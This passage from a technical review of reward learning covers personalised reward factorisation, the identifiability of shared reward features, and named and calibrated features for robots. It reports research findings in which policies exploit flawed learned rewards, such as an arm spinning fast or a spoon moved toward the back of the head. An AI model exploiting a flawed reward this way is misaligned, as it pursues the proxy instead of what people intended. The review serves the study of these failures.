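*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same model at about the same time and tested it with 28 volunteers. The features came from language models playing 84 users, each with two traits such as a preference for concise answers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to determine their weights, then 15 more between a personalised answer and GPT-4o's default answer. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). No volunteer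 judged answers personalised for someone else, so part of this gain may come from changes that most people like.

Shenfeld and colleagues also improved both stages of the method. Learning features and weights together is unstable, so they start from a singular value decomposition of the matrix of users' answers. For a new user, they choose the pair of responses whose predicted preference is most uncertain under the current weights. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

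### What many heads determine

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves a theorem that shows how having many heads improves identifiability. The theorem covers models that assign each option y, given an input x, a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), such as classifiers and language models that predict the next token. The same argument works for reward heads.

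Let Δ be the difference between the feature vectors of two responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons from rater h determine the log-odds w_h·Δ. Suppose another model, with feature differences Δ′ and weights w_h′, predicts the same preferences. Then, for every rater and every pair of responses,

w_h′·Δ′ = w_h·Δ.

If there are d features, choose d raters and put their weight vectors in the rows of two matrices, W for the first model and W′ for the second. The d equations become W′Δ′ = WΔ. If both matrices are invertible,

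Δ′ = W′⁻¹WΔ = AΔ,

where A is the same for every pair of responses. The raters' preferences therefore determine all feature differences up to one invertible linear map. The features themselves can also differ by a vector that depends only on the prompt, because this vector cancels from Δ.

The argument needs at least d raters, and their weight vectors must span all d dimensions. The weight vectors of a hundred raters who disagree only about length would span at most two dimensions. For a classifier with M features, Roeder and colleagues require M + 1 classes, because a classifier's probabilities depend only on differences between the classes' scores. A rater's choice between two responses already gives a full equation for Δ, so d raters are enough.

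A single rater provides one equation, which determines w·Δ and leaves the features otherwise free. An ordinary reward model with 4,096 features and one head is in this situation. Next-token prediction constrains the features much more, because each token acts as a class and, according to Bose and colleagues, modern vocabularies contain 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. This may be why a reward model built from a language model can keep features that its single head doesn't need.

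With 60 raters, RFM can satisfy the counting condition if it has 32 features, but not if it has 128. When seven reward models are used as the training raters, they determine at most seven combinations of the features. A model can still predict well without meeting the condition, because accurate predictions are possible with features that the data only partly determine. The theorem also applies only approximately to the simulated people, because they never make mistakes and so, like strictly optimal demonstrators, don't reveal the log-odds.

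### Whether each dimension is a criterion

Barreto and colleagues suggest interpreting each learned feature as a criterion that people use, and each weight as how much a rater values it. The theorem doesn't support this, because the map A can mix the criteria. Suppose three raters judge responses by length and formality, and another network learns the sum and the difference of these two quantities:

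| | Length, formality | Sum, difference | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature differences for one pair | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | |
| Weights of rater 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Weights of rater 2 | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Weights of rater 3 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 4 |

Both networks predict the same log-odds for every rater, but rater 3 seems to care about one feature in the first and about two features equally in the second. Adding a thousand raters wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the same change of feature basis would convert all their weights too. Shenfeld and colleagues state this ambiguity and say it caused the extreme feature and weight values they saw in training.

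It also affects comparisons between people. In the first network, the weight vectors of raters 1 and 2 are at right angles, as if their tastes were unrelated. If the values of the length feature were ten times larger, their weights would be (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which point in almost opposite directions. Grouping users by the similarity of their weights could therefore give different groups for two networks that make identical predictions.

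Mixed dimensions can even reverse a ranking, as *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) proves for ratings that depend on both quality and ideology. For example, suppose a rating is q + u·v, where q is a note's quality, v is its ideological position and u is the rater's. Note A has q = 2 and v = 0, while note B has q = 1 and v = 1. Adding 2v to every note's quality and subtracting 2 from every rater's u leaves all the ratings unchanged, but B's quality is now 3 while A's is still 2. The paper concludes that no method can reliably rank notes by quality from ratings alone.

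The raters' average reward doesn't depend on the feature basis, apart from the usual constant for each prompt. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe and separates the preferences users share from those on which they diverge. If the shared part is the average reward, it has a clear meaning for a given group of raters, but defining the individual directions of disagreement still requires a rule for choosing between bases.

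### Assumptions that select a basis

Shenfeld and colleagues penalised the squared length of each user's weight vector. This keeps the weights small but, like the unit-length prior in Bayesian REX, doesn't determine the rotation of the features. To interpret the features, they looked at principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and had GPT-4 label each dimension from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" resembled some of the simulated users' traits. This is good evidence that the features contain information about those traits, but weaker evidence that each axis is a separate criterion, because principal components depend on which responses are in the dataset and GPT-4 could also have labelled a mixture of criteria.

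*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) requires the directions of disagreement to be orthogonal to the consensus and adds a rule that fixes their rotation. The solution is then unique except for signs. These rules make results reproducible, but the chosen axes may not match the criteria the judges actually use.

LoRe's restriction on the weights also narrows the choice of basis but does not always make it unique. If two people have rewards r₁ and r₂, LoRe could use these as its basis, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). It could also use the more extreme rewards (4r₁ − r₂)/3 and (4r₂ − r₁)/3, with weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Assuming that each basis reward belongs to a person in the data would rule out the second option. This assumption is plausible for the most diverse PersonalLLM setting, where each simulated user closely follows one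 of ten reward models, but less so for people in general.

Another option is to prefer sparse components. In the example with length and formality, raters 1 and 2 each use a single feature of the second network, so sparsity would favour that network if they were the only raters. That choice is correct only if people judge by few criteria. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) trains sparse and diverse reward components and reports the best adaptation among the methods it tested on PersonalLLM. The test had only five simulated users, and a single reward was already right 92.4% of the time on average.

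Data with more structure can resolve part of the ambiguity. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) models ratings that vary by language model, prompt and rater. Under Kruskal's condition, the factors are unique up to their order and scale. If the same factors vary in strength from one rater to another, a mixture of the factors that reproduces one rater's table of scores will generally fail to reproduce another's. This result assumes that the factors combine in the same way for every rater.

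### Causal factors and attribute scores

Some reward models assign a meaning to parts of the network in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split a language model's hidden state into two vectors. One is for causal factors, which actually make people prefer a response, and the other is for everything else, such as length or flattery. The linear reward head receives only the causal vector. Besides the usual preference loss, training uses:

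- a penalty on the information in each vector, which discourages the causal one from keeping details it doesn't need;
- an adversarial head that tries to predict preferences from the non-causal vector, while the encoder learns to make it fail;
- a reconstruction loss, which requires the two vectors together to retain the original hidden state.

These losses separate information that predicts preferences from information that doesn't, but a feature can predict preferences without causing them. If longer answers usually win in the training data only because they tend to be more accurate, length still helps to predict which answer wins. The preference loss then trains the causal vector to include length, and the adversarial loss trains the other vector to exclude it. Determining whether length or accuracy causes the preference requires examples where the two don't go together, or an assumption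 about which one matters.

Yang and colleagues report that their reward models are more accurate on mathematics and dialogue and less sensitive to length and flattery. The design may help in practice, perhaps because the information penalty removes weak cues. But the causal vector has only one linear head, so the preference data determine a single combination of its entries.

Labelled scores give an output a meaning more directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attach two linear heads to the same features. One learns from ordinary comparisons, while the other has several outputs, trained by regression to predict people's scores for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, each of the second head's outputs equals the average score that annotators would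 give for its attribute. The labels therefore fix each output's meaning, scale and sign, so the network can't swap the helpfulness and verbosity outputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested the reward models on prompts from a different source than the training data. A separate, stronger reward model gave higher scores to policies optimised for the joint model than to policies optimised for the alternatives. The result held even when only the comparison head provided the reward, so training on attributes probably improved the shared features.

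They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a comparison score of r guarantees an average attribute score of at least c·r − ε, where c and ε are constants. They argue from this that the comparison head can guide choices about the attributes. But a higher guaranteed minimum doesn't imply a higher average attribute score. For example, if c = 1 and ε = 2, comparison scores of 3 and 2 guarantee attribute averages of at least 1 and 0, but the actual averages could be 1 and 4.

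The attribute labels name the outputs of the second head but not the features below it. With k attributes and one comparison head, the data determine at most k + 1 combinations of the features. The comparison head also takes the unnamed features as input, so its weights don't show how much helpfulness or verbosity contributes to people's choices. They would show this only if the head took the attribute scores as input.

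## Features taught by people: whether the weights can be read

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a reward model for text whose head takes only concept scores as input, so its weights are readable as long as each score measures the concept it is named after. People label responses for concepts such as helpfulness and correctness, and the training procedure selects which labels to collect by how informative they are likely to be. Robotics researchers had turned to named features earlier, because a robot's built-in feature list often lacks a feature that matters to a particular user.

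### Teaching a missing feature

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and the owner pushes it aside. If the reward has no feature for the laptop, no change of weights can explain the push. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let the owner teach the missing feature directly:

1. The robot estimates how well its current features can explain the push. If they explain it poorly, it asks for feature traces.
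2. To give a trace, the person places the arm where the feature is strongest, above the laptop, and moves it steadily to where the feature is absent.
3. A small network learns to output a number between 0 and 1. Each state in a trace should have a higher value than every later one, so a trace of 39 states, the average length, gives 741 comparisons. All starting states count as equal, and so do all end states.
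4. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the original push. The push reduced the laptop feature's total along the route, so the robot raises the penalty on that feature.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm in three tasks. Each true reward depended on one feature the robot already had and one that an expert taught it. With up to ten traces, the reward learned using the taught feature was closer to the true one than the reward that deep maximum entropy IRL learned from the same number of demonstrations. However, the expert knew which feature was missing, while IRL had to infer it from demonstrations of the whole task.

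Twelve volunteers with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator. Rewards built on their features still beat the IRL baseline, although the weights came from an expert's corrections. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to learning a reward from scratch, where the person teaches each feature separately, then how to combine them.

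### Features that depend on context

Distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot but hardly at all when it is off. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) keeps the weight on stove distance constant and lets the feature change with the context. Each calibrated feature is a small network that maps a base feature, such as distance in metres, and the whole state to a number between 0 and 1.

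To train it, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it better respects the stove distance. The person can also answer that the two states are equal, which is natural if the stove is off in both. Each feature has its own questions and its own network. The researchers then freeze the networks and fit a linear head to ordinary comparisons, in which the person chooses the state they prefer overall.

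They compared this with a representation shared by many reward heads, much like the reward-feature model. In simulation, an arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Each scene had three features, which depended on two contextual quantities such as the stove's heat and the cup's fullness. Both methods first received 300 answers from a simulated person. The calibrated features used 100 each, while the baseline spread its answers over 1, 10, 25 or 50 different rewards. Both then learned ten new rewards from a few comparisons each. The table gives their accuracy on further comparisons, using the best version of the baseline:

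| Object carried | Calibrated, 5 comparisons | Shared, 5 comparisons | Calibrated, 10 comparisons | Shared, 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

In a simpler experiment, where context affected only one feature, the lead reached 14.9 percentage points. The calibrated method could use all its questions on the affected feature and leave the other two unchanged.

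The true rewards were weighted sums of three calibrated features, so the linear head had the right form by construction. The baseline's representation had seven outputs, but rewards built from three features can determine at most three combinations of those outputs, and only up to mixing. With 50 heads, each received only six answers.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach two features, distance from a person and distance from a stove. The participants rated how well each version matched their preference, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating was 12.3 for the plain distance, 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. Most of the benefit came within a few minutes of teaching. The participants rated each feature separately, and the study did not test whether a reward combining them would match their preferences.

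### What a name settles

Suppose the features are stove distance x and laptop distance y. A shared representation could just as well contain x − y and y, with different weights in the head. A network that people train on stove distance can't output x − y, because people judge two states with the same x to be equal even when y differs, while x − y differs between them. Their answers also determine the sign of the feature. Each output must fit its own data, so different head weights can no longer make up for an arbitrary mixture of the features.

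The scale of the weights is still a convention, which Forsey-Smerek and colleagues set by rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 over the training data. If each metre from the stove adds 2 to the reward and the data cover distances from 0 to 0.8 metres, the weight is 1.6. If the data only go up to 0.4 metres, the weight is 0.8. A larger weight on the stove than on the laptop therefore doesn't show that the person cares more about the stove, unless we know both ranges.

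Comparisons can leave a more serious ambiguity, because people who always answer correctly reveal only the order of the states. Squaring a feature between 0 and 1 keeps that order but changes the spacing. Suppose moving from 0 to 0.5 is worth as much as moving from 0.5 to 1. In the squared feature, the second step is three times as large as the first, so no single weight gives both steps their true value. If people's mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the frequencies of those mistakes would also determine the spacing. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' simulated people made few mistakes, and the researchers attribute part of the error in the learned features to having only the order.

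### Features that move together

Separate names don't help if two features always change together. Suppose a person sits right behind the laptop, so that on every route the arm could take, its distance d from the laptop equals its distance from the person. The reward is then

w₁d + w₂d = (w₁ + w₂)d.

If the laptop and person features are always equal in the demonstrations, weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1) on them all predict the same behaviour, so the demonstrations determine only the sum of the weights. If the person later moves to another chair, a robot with weights (2, 0) still avoids the laptop but may pass very close to the person. Rolland and colleagues exclude equal features by requiring linear independence.

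This ambiguity is exact only if the two distances agree on all the available routes. If they agree only on the demonstrated routes, the routes the demonstrator passed over can still separate the weights. With comparisons, the ambiguity is exact if both features change by the same amount between the two options in every pair shown.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a video game with the same problem. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. Language can supply the missing information. *Masked IRL* (2025) has a language model decide, from a demonstration and an instruction, which parts of the state are irrelevant, and trains the reward to ignore them. An instruction to keep away from the laptop would separate the two weights if the language model interpreted it correctly.

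### Accurate predictions from the wrong cues

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how much damage correlated inputs can do. They trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, then trained policies on the learned rewards:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
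|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training can't explain these failures, because the failed policies received higher learned rewards than the successful ones. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast. The resulting states were so unlike the training data that the problem did not show up in accuracy on held-out comparisons.

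Removing inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as joint angles and velocities, greatly improved the reaching policy. A short list of named features excludes such inputs automatically. Removing them did not help with feeding, where the misleading cue was part of a relevant feature. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the reward network learned the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The policy then moved the spoon towards the back of the head. Someone who taught "distance from the mouth" using only traces in front of the face could produce the same error, even though the feature was labelled correctly.

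Leaving out relevant information can also make the policy fail. In another feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network received all the relevant information, but only 4.0% of the time when the network received no information about the food. In the second case, the policy moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The incomplete reward also put more weight on joint movements irrelevant to the task, much as the missing feature for switching distorted the weight in the two-state problem.

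### Networks that do not compute what their name says

Even perfect labels don't guarantee that a network computes the intended quantity. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a convolutional network to predict a reward of 1 when an agent reached a goal block and 0 otherwise. The agent covers the block when it arrives. A saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output, suggested that the network's prediction depended on whether a goal block was visible anywhere.

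Michaud and colleagues then tested the network on images they edited by hand. It output about 1 when the image contained no goal, although the agent had reached nothing. It output about 0 when the image contained two goals and the agent reached one of them. In the Atari game Seaquest, another reward network relied mainly on the displayed score.

These mistakes did not always matter. When the researchers permanently placed two goals in the gridworld, policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one. Inspecting a reward can show that its output is wrong, but many changes in output, including potential shaping, don't affect behaviour. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) therefore replaces a learned reward with a simpler equivalent one before inspection. The mistakes in the gridworld reward could still matter in a different environment,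 though. Michaud and colleagues point out that if an object could remove all the goal blocks, their learned reward would send the agent to it.

Taught features have similar faults. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train networks on the arm's positions and orientations together, because the two were spuriously correlated, and showed results for networks that received only one of them. Some calibrated features still varied with distance when the stove was off. With a full cup, the calibrated laptop distance was low almost everywhere, even where it should have risen. Testing a named feature on deliberately varied states, as Michaud and colleagues did, is a better check than reading its weight.

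### Sparse features with names added later

A sparse autoencoder represents a language model's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained one on 50 million text sequences, froze its encoder and put a linear reward head on top. They then trained the head and the language model's lower layers on about 80,000 comparisons. GPT-4o named features only after this training, based on the passages that activated them.

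The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, while a larger conventional model scored 71.8. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size reduced the score to 68.4. Pretraining evidently helps accuracy, but better accuracy doesn't show that the features' names are right. Training changes the activations that enter the frozen encoder, so a feature's meaning can change even though its parameters stay the same.

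The feature names are sometimes imprecise. The feature labelled "derogatory and offensive" was also active on advice to live frugally, move often and use aliases. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) likewise reports a feature associated with procedural language that also responded to common function words, and calls its interpretation suggestive.

The linear head does make it possible to calculate exactly how changing a weight affects the reward. If a feature's activation is 3 and its weight rises by 0.1, the reward rises by 0.3. Zhang and colleagues used this to raise the scores of safe responses by changing the weight of a single safety feature, with little effect on other responses. But changing the text has a different effect, because it usually alters many features at once.

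Methods that decompose an existing reward model are less exact. *IR³* (2026) recovers a reward by IRL and uses a sparse autoencoder to break it down into features, and *reward-lens* (2026) provides similar tools. *reward-lens* acknowledges that the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, so part of the reward is not assigned to any feature.

Judging a feature's effect from when it is active is also risky. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, switched off single features in language models and recorded how the output changed. A linear probe, which is a linear model fitted to the activations, predicted the right sign in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for gradients. Zhang and colleagues' reward head is part of the model rather than a probe, so this finding doesn't cast doubt on how the head calculates reward. But it is a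 reason to test the features by intervention before relying on their names.

### The case for a short list of named terms

Named features let a robot work out which weights are still uncertain and ask about them in words. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks at how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If the arm always stays the same distance from the stove, the demonstrator was probably paying attention to the stove. If its distance from people varies widely, the demonstrations may give little information about that weight. This test could give the wrong answer when features are correlated, since a feature can vary little because it moves with another that the demonstrator controls carefully.

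Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the same diagnosis to choose comparisons. They start from the distribution over weights that the demonstrations imply. They keep the estimate for features the person demonstrated well, make it completely uncertain for neglected ones, and move it close to zero for features a language model judges irrelevant. The robot then picks the most informative comparisons and can tell the person which feature to focus on.

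In simulation, the edited distribution improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13.0% over standard active learning after five comparisons. In a study with 12 people, both the edited distribution and the explanations led to significantly better rewards. However, the researchers gave the participants their objectives, and the robot already had correct information about which features were underspecified, so the study shows that targeted questions help when that information is correct.

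Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. If people judge only the distance from a person, we can't learn from their answers how to trade it off against distance from the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations rose at first and then declined. Merker and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to 1, so a growing weight on one feature eventually forces the others down. If the weight on the person reaches 0.9, the weight on the laptop can be at most 0.44, regardless of the demonstrations.

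Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, begin with a written description of the task. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters. For example, "avoid traffic" leads to "minimise time", which is measured as the trip's duration in seconds. The designer then maps which quantities cause which others, and an algorithm selects the least demanding set that accounts for all of them. Finally, a person compares hypothetical outcomes, and each answer rules out some possible directions for the weight vector.

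Shi and Knox defend the linear form for the usual reasons, such as easier computation and interpretation, and add that the features can still express nonlinear preferences. Hypothetical comparisons are also useful because they can vary one feature while holding fixed another that usually changes with it. But the paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, and its method assumes every answer is correct, so a single mistake can permanently exclude the true weights.

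Removing redundant features also changes what the remaining weights mean. Suppose each unit of harsh braking lowers the reward by 2 through added risk and causes 3 units of discomfort, each of which lowers it by 1. If only braking stays on the list, its weight is −5. That weight is correct for choosing between trips, but only −2 of it reflects how much the person minds the risk.

### Combinations and exceptions

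Many preferences don't add up feature by feature. Suppose a knife costs 4 when it is both close to a person and pointing at them, and nothing otherwise. As in Objectworld, no weighted sum of the two base features fits. Calibrated features can fit, because each network takes the whole state as input, but they can do it in several ways:

| When closeness counts | When pointing counts | Weights |
|---|---|---|
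| Only if the knife points at the person | Never | (−4, 0) |
| Never | Only if the knife is close | (0, −4) |
| Only if the knife points at the person | Only if the knife is close | (−2, −2) |

All three rewards are the same, but the weights depend on whether the person thinks of the danger in terms of distance or direction when answering questions about each feature. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' distinction between a constant preference and a changing feature is also partly a matter of definition, because halving the feature when the stove is cooler has the same effect on the reward as halving its weight.

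Tien and colleagues' scratching task involves a more complicated combination of conditions. A scratch counts only if the robot touches the right place, moves far enough from the previous point of contact and doesn't press too hard. The learned rewards failed even with more data, larger networks, error-free preferences and no irrelevant inputs. Adding a single feature that indicated a completed scratch improved performance sharply. A linear head can use such a combination only after someone has recognised it and added it as a feature.

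People may not think of their preferences one feature at a time, either. One of Merker and colleagues' participants liked balancing the features, and another was unsure how much priority to give the one the robot had named. In the calibrated-feature study, seven of the 12 participants described the same general preference about the stove, and the other five each had a variation. One wanted the robot's hand to stay further away from a hotter stove, except when it was holding a spatula. A calibrated feature could learn this exception if its inputs identified the utensil, but the name "stove distance" would not reflect it.
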